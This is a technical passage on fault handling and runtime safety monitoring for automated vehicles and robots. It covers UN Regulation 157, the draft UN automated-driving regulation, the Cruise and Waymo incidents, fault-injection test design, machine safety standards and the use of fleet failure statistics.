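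### Ten seconds for a driver: UN Regulation 157

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that keep their lane by themselves at up to 130 km/h, with a driver available to take over. They may do so only on roads that have a barrier between the two directions and no pedestrians or cyclists. In the version that took effect in January 2023, the timing after a fault is:

| Time after detection | What the car does |
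|---|---|
| 0 s | Asks the driver to take over, and keeps driving |
| By 4 s | Escalates the warning, with vibration or another signal the driver can feel |
| 10 s at the earliest | Starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre" if the driver has not responded |

In this manoeuvre the car stops by itself and is meant to brake no harder than 4 m/s². At 130 km/h, it covers 361 m during the ten seconds and another 163 m while braking, so it stops more than half a kilometre from where the fault occurred.

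The car can start the manoeuvre at once after a severe failure. A single sensor failure counts as severe only if something else also affects safe operation, so a car with one frozen sensor would normally have to keep driving for ten seconds. This is sensible only if its other sensors can cover for the frozen one. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake as hard as necessary or swerve without waiting for the ten seconds to end. Under the rule, any braking demand above 5 m/s² is an emergency manoeuvre.

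The United Nations regulation requires the car to stop in the place that reduces risk most in the circumstances. A car approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes to get there. It normally waits 3 s before starting the lane change, and should not make a car behind brake harder than 3.7 m/s². The limit for an ordinary lane change is 3.0 m/s², so the regulation allows slightly more disruption to other traffic when the car is trying to reach its stopping place. Once the car has stopped, its hazard lights stay on and it must not move again without manual input.

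The delivery vehicle has no driver and uses city streets, so this regulation does not apply to it.

### The new UN regulation on automated driving

As of early December 2026, a broader regulation is close to taking effect but is not yet law. The UN's vehicle forum adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the draft the provisional number 185 and gave countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object, the regulation will enter into force at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027.

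The draft covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers. It relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on tests with a fixed pass mark, as a Japanese co-chair explained in a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). UN News (2026) adds that auditors will check the safety management system throughout the product's life.

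The new rules use the term "mitigated risk condition" for the state a vehicle reaches when it cannot continue. According to draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the requirements specify when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how it should get there or where it should end up. The drafters expect a full stop with the parking brake on. Their examples range from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking spot.

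This leaves a lot for the safety case to justify. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records a related point that SAE, the American engineering association, made in April 2026. Manufacturers have to report a vehicle that fails to reach a mitigated risk condition but not, under that heading, one that stops in an unsafe place or gets into conflict with others on the way. GlobalAutoRegs also records that in September Britain still listed the definition of the condition and the duties that follow it as open questions.

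China's mandatory standard GB 44721:2026, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, is more specific. It requires a vehicle that can drive without human backup to stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how severe the failure is. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027.

The United States belongs to a different vehicle treaty, under which the UN forum prepared a parallel text. Each country decides how much of that text to put into national law, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American vehicle safety regulator. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) reports that Congress has not passed any law that explicitly sets safety standards for automated vehicles.

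### Robot arms, drones and robots that balance

For factory machines, the standard IEC 60204-1 defines three kinds of stop:

| Stop category | What the machine does | Suitable when |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to the motors at once, leaving brakes or friction to stop the arm | The motor drives may not obey commands |
| 1 | Brakes with the motors, then cuts their power | The drives work, but the arm should not restart by itself |
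| 2 | Brakes with the motors and keeps them powered to hold position | The arm is healthy and a person has come too close for a moment |

A category 0 stop can be unsafe because it cuts power. An arm without holding brakes will sag, and an electromagnet will drop its load. A category 2 stop is smooth, but it depends on the same motors and electronics that might have failed. If the failed claim is "the shoulder motor follows its commands", the controller should not try to brake with that motor.

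A flying drone cannot stand still with its power off. If its motors cut out at a height of 50 m, it hits the ground after about 3.2 s at 31 m/s, ignoring air resistance. Descending at 2 m/s takes 25 s, and the drone must keep enough battery charge for that and be able to measure its height. It can fly home if it loses its radio link, but if it loses track of its position it cannot navigate home, so landing where it is may be better. Deliberately cutting the motors makes sense only when continued flight is even more dangerous, for example if the drone is heading for a crowd and no longer responds to steering.

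A robot that balances on two legs falls when its power is cut, for the same reason that a person who faints does. The timing shows how little room there is. Suppose a humanoid's centre of mass is 0.9 m above the ground and leans 1.6 cm ahead of its ankles. If the legs stay stiff but the ankles stop correcting, the effective lean, which takes account of speed as well as position, grows as

lean × e^(*t*/*τ*), with *τ* = √(height / gravity) = 0.30 s

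After about 0.6 s it reaches the toes, 12 cm ahead of the ankles. Ankle movement can then no longer keep the robot from falling, so the robot has to take a step. A backup controller therefore has to take over well before 0.6 s. Cutting the power is worse still, because the knees also give way.

The humanoid that Ding and colleagues tested took 0.3 to 1.0 s to reach a balanced stand and needed power throughout. A sensible sequence is to stop walking, lower the body into a stable crouch or sit, and only then cut the power. Some faults, such as a dead battery, make the robot fall whatever the software does, so the designer has to keep people out of reach of a fall. For a robot 1.7 m tall, that means at least 1.7 m from its feet.

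ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright, was still a draft in 2025.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then set off again to pull over, with the woman trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to about 7 mph (3 m/s).

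In the recall report it filed with NHTSA that November, Cruise said the software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, so it commanded the taxi to pull over out of traffic instead of staying where it was. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so they would remain stationary after this kind of collision.

Faster fault handling would not have helped after the first stop. The taxi was already stopped, the safest state available, and it moved again to pull over, which is usually safer. Pulling over is a reasonable response to a scraped door, since a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard. But it relies on the claim that nobody is under or against the vehicle, and a collision is strong evidence that this claim may be false.

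A live assurance case could have prevented the second movement only if somebody had written that claim down and made pulling over depend on it. A program that accepted the wrong classification as evidence would have approved the manoeuvre, just as the taxi's software did. The safer design keeps the vehicle stopped when evidence is missing. Few cars have sensors that can detect what is beneath them, so after a possible collision with a person, a vehicle should wait until somebody has checked. Blocking a lane for a few minutes does far less harm than dragging someone.

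### The power cut of December 2025

In December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark (Fortune, 2025). Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at intersections and failed to cross. Others stopped in the middle, where drivers had to swerve around them.

The taxis had no broken parts. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask for confirmation that a choice is safe. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage caused a spike in these requests, and the backlog delayed answers and added to the congestion. As the outage went on, Waymo suspended the service, told its vehicles to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves.

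Waymo does not say how many vehicles got stuck or how long they waited, so a failure rate can't be calculated from the 7,000 successful crossings. Asking a person for help works well until many vehicles need it at once and requests arrive faster than operators can answer them. Suppose 20 operators can each answer four requests a minute, for a total of 80. If 120 requests arrive every minute, the queue grows by 40 a minute. After ten minutes, 400 vehicles are waiting, and the next one to join the queue will wait five minutes.

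Waymo had introduced the confirmations out of caution when its fleet was smaller, and found that they worked during smaller outages. It has since given its vehicles information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. That should reduce requests, but a vehicle still needs a default action for any request that goes unanswered. For example, it could ask before entering a junction and, if no answer comes, wait behind the stop line or turn onto a quieter street.

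According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain pointed to the same gap in October 2026, when it suggested that the UN group might need new requirements for what a vehicle does when it expects remote support and doesn't get it.

### Matching the response to the failed claim

Cruise's taxi moved when it should have stayed still, and Waymo's taxis stood still where they should have kept moving. A general rule such as "always stop" or "always clear the road" would have been wrong in one of the two cases. The failed claim should therefore select the response. A designer can do this by elimination:

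1. Rule out every response that depends on the failed claim.
2. Rule out every response that cannot take effect before the deadline.
3. Of those left, choose the one that endangers other people least.

For the delivery vehicle's frozen sensor, with a view of 40 m, this leaves a single option:

| Response | Result |
|---|---|
| Continue slowly to the depot | Ruled out: needs distance readings |
| Pull over | Ruled out: needs distance readings |
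| Ask a person | Ruled out: takes up to 10 s, with 0.97 s available |
| Stop gently in the lane | Ruled out: needs 45 m |
| Brake hard | Remains: needs 22.5 m once the brakes act |

If a second, independent distance sensor confirmed that the road was clear, the vehicle could pull over instead of stopping suddenly in traffic. The extra sensor would mainly provide a better safe state and would not change how quickly the vehicle detects the freeze.

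Other failed claims lead to different responses:

| Failed claim | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The main steering motor works | Switch to the backup motor, slow down and pull over | The vehicle can still steer, but has no further backup |
| The brakes deliver the braking commanded | Slow at once with the drive motor and parking brake | Every second at full speed uses up road |
| Nobody is touching the vehicle | Stay still until a person has checked | Any movement could injure someone |
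| An operator answers within 10 s | Stop before the next junction, or park | A queue of requests may last for minutes |

The assurance case is useful for choosing a safe state if it contains an argument for each response as well as for normal driving. An argument for pulling over would include claims about the steering, the side view and the space beside the kerb. The computer that fills in the vehicle's stored table could then find which responses each failed claim rules out. Most cases concentrate on normal operation, so somebody would have to write these arguments first.

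After the hard stop, the delivery vehicle is stationary in a traffic lane. The deadline for stopping no longer applies, so the vehicle has time to contact an operator, who may check the video from all sides and let it move to the kerb at walking pace. If the stop followed a collision, the operator should leave the vehicle where it is and send help.

### What needless stops cost

A fast emergency stop can be harmful even when the vehicle's own path is safe. Suppose a car follows the delivery vehicle at 15 m/s with a gap of one second (15 m). Its driver reacts after 1.5 s and then brakes at 5 m/s². The result depends on how hard the delivery vehicle brakes:

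| Delivery vehicle brakes at | Result for the car behind |
|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | Hits it with a speed difference of 7.5 m/s |
| 4 m/s² | Hits it with a speed difference of 3.9 m/s |
| 2.5 m/s² | Stays at least 9 m away |

The driver behind the delivery vehicle is following too closely. At this speed, UN Regulation 157 requires an automated car to keep a gap of about 23 m, which would be just enough to avoid the first collision, but the delivery vehicle can't control how closely other drivers follow it.

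Such collisions have to be very rare for the monitor to prevent more injuries than it causes. If one in 10,000 of the fleet's 30,000 false alarms a year injured somebody, there would be three injuries a year. The fleet is also expected to have three dangerous sensor failures a year, so the monitor would cause at least as many injuries as it prevented, even if every failure would otherwise have hurt someone. If each needless stop also blocked a lane for five minutes, lanes would be blocked for a total of 2,500 hours a year.

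This average understates the harm when many vehicles stop at once. A hundred vehicles stopping in one district during a power cut can delay ambulances, whereas the same number of stops spread over a hundred days is a nuisance.

Safety engineers treat an unnecessary shutdown as a hazard in some designs. In the BMW system, the requirement that the automated driving function not switch off falsely is rated ASIL D, the strictest level, as is the requirement to prevent a collision by leaving the planned path. The draft UN regulation also covers unreasonable disruption to traffic, but in May 2026 its drafters were still revising the guidance on what that means, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

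Designers can make false alarms less disruptive by braking in stages. When the evidence for an obstacle is still weak, the delivery vehicle could brake gently at 2.5 m/s² and apply full braking only if the evidence grows. If confirmation takes 0.5 s, the vehicle slows by 1.25 m/s in that time and stops in 26.1 m, compared with 30.0 m if it had waited without braking. A false alarm then causes only a brief slowdown, which the driver behind can easily match.

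## Testing whether faults are handled sooner

The designer's calculation that the delivery vehicle will be braking fully within 0.60 s of a freeze may not hold in practice, because a real computer may be slower than its specification and a real fault may differ from the one the designer assumed. Engineers check such calculations by fault injection, which means deliberately causing faults in a simulator or on real hardware and recording what the system does. They run the same faults with and without a monitor to see whether it helps. Testing whether a live assurance case helps requires them to keep the monitor and remove only its link to the argument.

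### Designing a fair test

The faults have to be repeatable. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, provide 94 routines that corrupt camera, lidar or radar data in known ways, at four levels of severity. The software labels each frame with the type and severity of the fault, so an engineer knows exactly when the fault began. A recorded drive is enough to measure detection time, but measuring reaction time requires a simulator or a real vehicle, because braking doesn't change what the recording shows next. *FaultGene* (2026) describes a test that connects driving hardware to a simulator in a loop, which can capture delays that a pure simulation would leave out. The injected faults include late sensor timestamps, misaligned sensors and flipped bits in the processors.

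Each faulty run also needs a matching run without the fault. In *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks Within Autonomous Vehicle Software*, Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues (2024) tested the driver-assistance system OpenPilot by flipping two bits in one of the 5.8 million stored weights of its neural network. The simulated car crossed a lane line in 23.4% of runs with a random fault, but also in 10% of runs with no fault. *EAST* (2026), a study of simulated robots, paired each of 1,600 faulty runs with a fault-free run and an exact replay. The robot violated a safety requirement in 699 of the faulty runs and faced the intended safety challenge without a violation in another 531. In the remaining 370, it neither violated a requirement nor faced the challenge, and including such runs in a collision rate makes every monitor look better than it is.

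Tests should inject faults at random times. Detecting a freeze on the delivery vehicle takes 0.2 to 0.3 s, so a test that always injects the fault at the same point in the sensor's cycle can give a detection time that is wrong by up to 0.1 s. The results also depend on the traffic and the stage of the drive. In *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025), a delay in a simulated car's accelerator pedal sensor did no harm in the first 120 s but caused unacceptable engine speeds between 175 and 375 s.

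Random faults seldom include the worst ones. Schmedding and colleagues found that 2.6% of OpenPilot runs became hazardous when they injected faults into randomly chosen weights, compared with 22.7% when they chose from the 50 most influential weights. The software handed control back to the driver in 21.4% of the random runs and 18.3% of the targeted ones, so its safety checks intervened slightly less often for the more dangerous faults. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a program that automatically searches for harmful camera and lidar faults. A test should report random and targeted faults separately, because only the random ones can give a meaningful average.

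Engineers also have to decide what counts as a failure. In *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems*, Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues fed altered messages to robots and vehicles and checked for violations of safety rules, such as speed limits, as well as for software crashes. On one unmanned ground vehicle, they found 22 of the 27 bugs only by checking the safety rules.

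For each run, the test should record:

- detection time, from the injected fault to the alarm
- reaction time, from the alarm to full braking and to standstill
- missed faults, and false alarms per hour of fault-free driving
- collisions and their impact speeds

The clock should be separate from the computer under test, because an overloaded computer may record its alarm late. An average detection time leaves out the faults that the monitor missed, so the most useful single figure is the share of all injected faults for which the vehicle brakes fully before its deadline.

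The longest delay measured in a test may not be the worst case. If one message in 1,000 goes missing, a test of 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of containing no lost message. The report should therefore give the calculated maximum delay next to the longest measured one. Estimating how often a monitor misses faults also takes many runs. Detecting 300 faults out of 300 is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a monitor that misses 1% of faults.

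### The frozen sensor under four arrangements

Suppose engineers freeze the delivery vehicle's sensor 1,000 times at 15 m/s, each time just as an obstacle comes into view 40 m ahead. The vehicle has to be braking fully within 1.17 s. All the figures for this test are assumed, not measured:

- In 900 runs the readings repeat exactly. In the other 100, noise on the stuck value defeats the built-in repeat check.
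- The new check compares distance with wheel speed and raises the alarm at the third mismatch. It catches 80 of the 100 noisy freezes. In the other 20, the vehicle has no known fixed object in view.
- Looking up a response in the stored table takes less than a millisecond.

| Arrangement | Freezes handled in time | Detection, mean | Detection, worst | Full braking, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated failure rate and a yearly test | 0 | (none on the road) | (none on the road) | (none) |
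| Built-in repeat check | 900 | 0.25 s | 0.30 s | 0.60 s |
| Wheel-speed check added, no argument | 980 | 0.25 s | 0.30 s | 0.60 s |
| Same checks, linked to the argument by the table | 980 | 0.25 s | 0.30 s | 0.60 s |

With only a yearly test, the vehicle hits the obstacle 2.67 s after the freeze, long before a mechanic looks at the sensor. The linked system had 980 fewer collisions than the yearly test. The repeat check prevented 900 of them, the wheel-speed check prevented 80, and the argument prevented none. Comparing the linked system only with the yearly test would therefore wrongly credit the live assurance case with the whole reduction.

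Evaluating the assurance argument can even delay fault handling. If the vehicle evaluated all 1,369 elements of a large argument before braking, at the speed Wei and colleagues measured, it would miss the deadline in all 980 runs.

The argument is more likely to shorten the reaction time when a fault disables a check. Suppose a broken wire cuts off the wheel-speed signal to the new check, while everything else works. If the check is linked to the argument, claim G3 (the obstacle sensor reads correctly) loses part of its evidence. The table then requires the vehicle to pull over, which takes about 20 s. Otherwise, the vehicle may keep driving until the next shift, up to eight hours later.

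The safety benefit is still tiny if the faults are independent, because at 2 FIT the chance of a noisy freeze during those eight hours is about one in 60 million. A shared cause could make that chance far higher. A programmer could also write "pull over if the wheel-speed signal is lost" without an assurance case, so a fair test needs a fifth arrangement, in which engineers write such rules by hand from the same hazard analysis and in the same working time. If the team with the argument finds dependencies that the other team overlooks, the argument has helped, but mostly before the vehicle leaves the depot.

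### Emergency braking with monitors at several levels

Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2022), in *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection*, placed monitors at several points in a simulated emergency braking system. They used STPA, a hazard analysis method for finding unsafe commands and their possible causes, to choose which conditions to check. In the simulated car, a braking controller receives distances from radar and camera and tells a separate speed controller when to release the throttle. Some monitors checked what each controller did, and others checked the timing of messages between them.

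| Injected fault | Effect | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Braking controller sends the wrong status | Car brakes and accelerates at once, and the gap shrinks to 1.9 m instead of the required 2.4 m | Only by the monitor at the braking controller, well before the gap became unsafe |
| Extra messages flood the network | Distances reach the braking controller late | By the network monitor first, and "much earlier" than by the one at the braking controller |

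A check close to the cause can detect a fault before its effects spread, and a check further along may catch what the nearer one misses. But Gautham and colleagues don't give the monitors' delays in seconds, so a designer can't compare those delays with a deadline. They also describe only two hand-picked scenarios and report no false alarms. No assurance case ran alongside the checks, so the gain came from choosing and placing them well.

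The late check in the flooding scenario would not work for the frozen sensor. It requires the car to slow down when the time to collision is shorter than the time needed to stop. With the delivery vehicle's distance frozen at 60 m, the calculated time to collision stays at 4.0 s, longer than the 3.0 s it needs to stop.

### Missions with faulty commands

Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, injected faults into a planner's commands instead of its sensors. A faulty planner might skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted zone or use up the budget for the trip without hitting anything. Six arrangements faced the same traffic, layouts and fault schedules, with 108 runs each:

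| Runtime assurance | Missions completed | Faults detected | Fallbacks per run | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0 ms |
| Checks mission rules at the present moment | 0.44 | 0.41 | 30.3 | 0.003 ms |
| Predicts driving safety only | 0.48 | 0 | 2.8 | 0.075 ms |
| ORCA, a collision-avoidance method | 0.40 | 0 | 49.6 | 9.6 ms |
| Simplex, for driving safety | 0.44 | 0 | 1.4 | 12.2 ms |
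| Predicts driving safety and mission progress | 0.73 | 0.59 | 5.4 | 0.080 ms |

The uncertainty in the success rates is about ±0.09, so the first five rows are practically the same, while the last is clearly higher. Three of the monitors checked only driving safety and, as expected, detected none of these faults. Of the two monitors that checked the mission, the one that assessed only the present detected 41% of the faults, but the planner completed no more missions with it than without any monitor, because it often intervened too late for the vehicle to recover.

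The fallback reaction, slowing down and keeping to the lane, also limited the best monitor. It activated in all 30 of that monitor's failed missions but was not enough. Late or missed detection contributed to only nine of these failures, so a better fallback would have helped more than faster alarms.

Mission completion rose from 52% when the monitor predicted one step ahead to 72% with four steps, but only to 73% with eight. In runs without faults, the monitor rejected 1% to 11% of acceptable commands, depending on how far ahead it predicted. These rejection rates are weak evidence, because the success rates for the fault-free runs are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six runs per setting.

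### The missing comparison

In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of a safety layer by replaying the same faulty commands with and without it. They recorded a neural network's commands on an empty road, then replayed them with an obstacle in the lane, as if the network had failed to see it. The network alone hit the obstacle in all ten runs. Two versions of a lidar-based safety layer, tested in ten runs each, had no collisions. Ten runs without a collision are still compatible with a true collision rate as high as 26%, so the stronger evidence is the mathematical proof that the layer works within its stated assumptions.

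These experiments are good evidence that monitors can prevent collisions and failed missions, but they provide no evidence that evaluating the assurance case at runtime shortens detection or reaction time. Gautham and colleagues, Tsai and Hariri, and Bansal and colleagues all tested monitors without evaluating an assurance argument at runtime. Herd and Heinemann did evaluate one and showed how confidence in it changed, but they did not compare its timing with that of a plain alarm using the same cone counts. Wei and colleagues did not compare their tool with a separate range check either. Abeywickrama and colleagues list further frameworks that connect monitors to assurance cases, including one that modifies the argument automatically after a hazard.

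The missing experiment would not be hard to run in one of these simulators. Engineers could inject the same faults with the link to the argument switched on and then off, leaving the monitors and fallback unchanged. Only the runs whose outcomes differed would show whether the link helped. The test should include faults that disable a check or affect several functions at once, because the argument is most likely to help with those.

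### How a monitor can fail

A monitor may share a part with the function it guards. Bansal and colleagues use lidar for both the neural network and the safety layer, and assume that no sensor fails. A frozen lidar could therefore make both fail at once. They prove that a safety layer can use information from a separate branch of the software without weakening its guarantee against a failed obstacle detector, but must not use information that the detector depends on. If one program cleans up the lidar data for both the detector and the safety layer, for example, a bug in that program can hide the same obstacle from both. A shared power supply creates a similar problem, because a voltage drop that freezes the delivery vehicle's sensor could also stop the program that checks the sensor.

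Many robot joints have an encoder that measures the angle and sends its sine and cosine as two separate signals. A computer can check that sin² + cos² = 1. Hauke, Apfeld and colleagues (2020) note in *The SISTEMA Cookbook 4* that these analogue signals cannot freeze, because the circuit has nowhere to store them. But if the link between the motor shaft and the encoder breaks, the encoder stands still and keeps sending a pair of values that passes the check. Only another encoder with its own link to the shaft would reveal the break.

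The check itself may contain a bug. Zizyte and colleagues found that several systems exceeded their speed limits after receiving a negative speed or the special value "not a number". A check that raises an alarm when speed exceeds the limit will accept both, because a negative speed is below the limit and every comparison with "not a number" is false. On one drone platform, the forward and sideways speeds were each within the limit, but the combined speed was not. For example, a drone flying at 4 m/s in each direction moves at 5.7 m/s overall.

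Overload delays a monitor without stopping it. The delivery vehicle's monitor program should run every 0.05 s. If it still receives every stored reading, it can run as rarely as every 0.62 s on a dry road, or every 0.24 s on a wet road, and still meet the deadline. Engineers can test the effect of overload by running other demanding programs on the same computer while they inject the freeze.

The most dangerous failure is a monitor that fails silently, because the lack of an alarm then looks like the lack of a fault. Analog Devices' *Diagnostics on your Diagnostics* uses a simple model in which a failed diagnostic leaves every dangerous failure of the safety function undetected, including those it would normally catch. For the delivery vehicle's sensor, the rate of undetected dangerous failures rises from 10 to 100 FIT. IEC 61508 does not count the diagnostic's own failure as dangerous, so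 an assessor who looks only at dangerous failures may overlook it.

A regular "still running" signal helps, but it shows only that some part of the program is running. A better test is to feed the monitor recorded data from a frozen sensor while the vehicle is parked and check that the brakes receive the command.

### What the machine standards require

ISO 13849 and IEC 62061 cover the safety controls of machines, including factory robots. They do not apply to road vehicles, but both address the problem of a diagnostic that fails. ISO 13849 has a category for a single working channel with separate test equipment. IFA, the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains the conditions for using the standard's simplified calculation:

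- The test equipment's mean time to a dangerous failure must be at least half that of the channel it tests. If the channel fails dangerously at 100 FIT, the test equipment may fail at up to 200 FIT.
- Tests must run at least 100 times as often as the safety function has to act, or exceptionally 25 times. Alternatively, the test can run at the moment of need, if the machine detects the fault and stops before the hazard.
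- The designer must take measures against failures with a common cause.

The part that evaluates the test results must normally be outside the working channel, for example in a separate watchdog circuit. A freeze check that ran as a program on the driving computer, with no other protection, would not meet this requirement.

Analog Devices gives the reliability condition as a failure rate no more than half that of the safety function, or 50 FIT in this example. That is four times as strict as IFA's version, so an assessor should check the standard itself. Testing 25 times as often instead of 100 times makes much less difference, raising the calculated rate of dangerous failures from 230 to 250 FIT in an example from Hauke and colleagues.

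IEC 62061 treats diagnostics as separate functions. According to Analog Devices, clause 7.4.4 of the 2021 edition says a diagnostic must either meet the same requirements for design quality and failure rate as the safety function or be tested every two years. The two-year interval assumes a full test of the safety function every ten years.

Two years between tests of the monitor would be a long time for a fleet. Suppose monitors fail unnoticed at an assumed rate of 200 FIT (200 failures per billion hours). If 10,000 delivery vehicles each drove 3,000 hours a year, six monitors would fail every year, and each failure would go unnoticed for a year on average. At any time, about six vehicles would be driving without a working monitor. That may be tolerable, but a faulty software update could disable the monitor on all 10,000 vehicles at once. A test at every start-up would detect this before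 the next trip.

### The cost of independence

A separate monitor needs its own processor, power supply and connection to the brakes, and failures in these parts can also stop the vehicle unnecessarily. At an assumed rate of 500 FIT, such failures would add 15 stops a year across the fleet, which is negligible compared with the 30,000 false alarms calculated for the camera monitor.

Keeping information away from the monitor can cost much more. In another experiment by Bansal and colleagues, the obstacle stood in the neighbouring lane, where it posed no danger:

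| Arrangement | Routes completed | Average time when completed |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Safety layer without lane information | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Safety layer with the network's lane information | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

Without lane information, the safety layer usually made an emergency stop for an obstacle that the car would have passed safely. With that information, the car usually just released the throttle.

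Using lane information makes the safety layer depend on the network's lane estimate. If the network misses an obstacle and also misplaces the lane, the safety layer may wrongly place the obstacle in the next lane and ignore it. As an invented example, suppose a lane error alone causes harm 20% of the time, an unprotected missed obstacle causes harm 90% of the time, and a lane error misleads the safety layer half the time. When both errors occur together, the formulas of Bansal and colleagues give a 20% chance of harm if the safety layer ignores the lane information, 56% if it uses it and 92% if there is no safety layer.

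Bansal and colleagues point out that neither version of the safety layer guarantees protection when the obstacle and lane estimates are both wrong. Both estimates come from one neural network using the same cameras and lidar, so glare or a dirty lens could plausibly corrupt them together. The test injected only missed obstacles and assumed correct lane positions. Before relying on shared information, a designer should also inject faults that corrupt both estimates at once.

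## Using fleet records to find claims that fail slowly

Fault injection can show how quickly the delivery vehicle reacts when its sensor freezes, but not how often sensors freeze on the road. The sensor's calculated rate of dangerous failures is 100 FIT, or one in 10 million hours. A vehicle that runs 10 hours a day would take about 2,700 years to run that many hours, so its own record can't show whether the rate is right.

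Wear can also be too slow to notice within a trip. Suppose fine scratches on the sensor window shorten the distance at which obstacles first appear by 1 m a month, from 70 m. That is 3 cm a day, while individual detections vary by 5 m, so no alarm threshold could find the change in a day's driving. But if the vehicle logs 100 detections a day, each daily average is accurate to about 0.5 m, and the decline becomes visible within about two months. Claim G2 (the sensor can pick out any relevant obstacle at 60 m) becomes false only after ten months, so the operator has time to replace the window.

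### Correcting a calculated failure rate

Suppose an operator runs 4,000 delivery vehicles for 10 hours a day, or 40,000 hours a day in total. At 100 FIT, the operator should expect one dangerous sensor failure every 250 days. Bayesian updating combines the calculated rate with the failures that actually occur. For a constant failure rate, the usual method treats the calculation as if it were earlier experience of *a* failures in *b* hours. After *k* real failures in *T* real hours, the estimate becomes:

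updated rate = (*a* + *k*) / (*b* + *T*)

In statistical terms, the calculated rate is the mean of a gamma distribution and the number of failures follows a Poisson distribution. The ratio *a*/*b* has to equal 100 FIT, but the engineer chooses how much weight the calculation gets. After 250 days, the results for two choices are:

| Failures in 250 days | Calculation counts as 1 failure in 10 million hours | Calculation counts as 10 failures in 100 million hours |
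|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 FIT | 91 FIT |
| 1 | 100 FIT | 100 FIT |
| 3 | 200 FIT | 118 FIT |
| 5 | 300 FIT | 136 FIT |

The lighter weight puts the true rate between 5 and 300 FIT with 90% probability. It suits a handbook figure better, given the errors that Peter and colleagues found in such predictions. With the heavier weight, observing five failures when the calculation predicted one would barely change the estimate.

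An operator who wants to show that the rate is below 100 FIT without relying on the calculation needs much more driving. The probability of no failures in *T* hours at a rate λ is e^(−λ*T*), which falls to 5% when λ*T* is 3.0. At 100 FIT, that takes 30 million hours, or about 750 days without a failure. A single failure in that time raises the total to about 1,190 days. With the lighter-weight Bayesian calculation, 500 failure-free days would be enough, because the handbook figure counts as the other 250 days.

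Even a good sensor will often fail this test. If its true rate is 50 FIT, half the calculated figure, the chance of 750 days without a failure is only 22%. To confirm the 10 FIT that the diagnostics miss, the operator would need 7,500 failure-free days, about 20 years, and a way to detect failures that raise no alarm. At rates this low, fleet records can show that a claim is wrong much sooner than they can confirm it.

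### Flagging a component that fails too often

In *Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime*, Jaradat and Punnekkat connect this kind of counting to the assurance case. Engineers first calculate the probability of a hazard from the components' assumed failure rates. They then rank the components by how much each one's failure would raise that probability, and work out the highest failure rate each could have before the system missed its target. They record that limit in a "safety contract", which also identifies the part of the argument that relies on the rate. In operation, a program divides the number of failures by the hours run. If the result reaches the limit, the program marks the contract as broken, and engineers reopen that part of the case.

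In this example, a warehouse vehicle has two lidar sensors and one control computer. The computer can fail at 8.5 times its assumed rate before the vehicle misses its target, while each lidar can fail at about 8,000 times its assumed rate because the other lidar still works when one fails. It is therefore more important to monitor the computer's failure rate.

The limits need recalculating. They are far too strict because Jaradat and Punnekkat compare the probability of failure over a whole year with a target for a single hour. The computer's limit comes to 0.0034 FIT, but with consistent units it would be almost 100 FIT. The confidence calculation in the published algorithm also mistakenly counts undetected failures twice and leaves out detected ones.

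Comparing the raw rate with a limit also gives many false alarms early on. Suppose the delivery vehicle's case can tolerate 200 FIT from the sensor. One failure within the first 125 days would put the observed rate above that limit, and the chance of this is 39% even if the true rate is 100 FIT. A better rule might be to reopen the claim after four failures in 250 days, which would happen only 2% of the time at 100 FIT. But this rule would be slow to find even a fivefold error, because at 500 FIT the fourth failure would come after 200 days on average.

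### Gradual loss of margin

Claims can also become false because people relax the safeguards that support them. Denney and Pai call this "practical drift", a term from aviation. Staff make a small change to improve performance, nothing bad happens, and the change becomes normal. Risk rises above the approved level even though the system appears to be operating safely. Denney and Pai distinguish this drift from changes in the environment, such as markings that wear away.

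The delivery vehicle's operator could make two such changes to its approved settings:

| Setting | Time from freeze to full braking | Latest safe start of full braking, dry road | Latest safe start, wet road |
|---|---|---|---|
| As approved | 0.60 s | 1.17 s | 0.79 s |
| Alarm at the fourth repeat instead of the third, to reduce false alarms | 0.70 s | 1.17 s | 0.79 s |
| Speed limit also raised from 15 to 16 m/s | 0.70 s | 0.90 s | 0.50 s |

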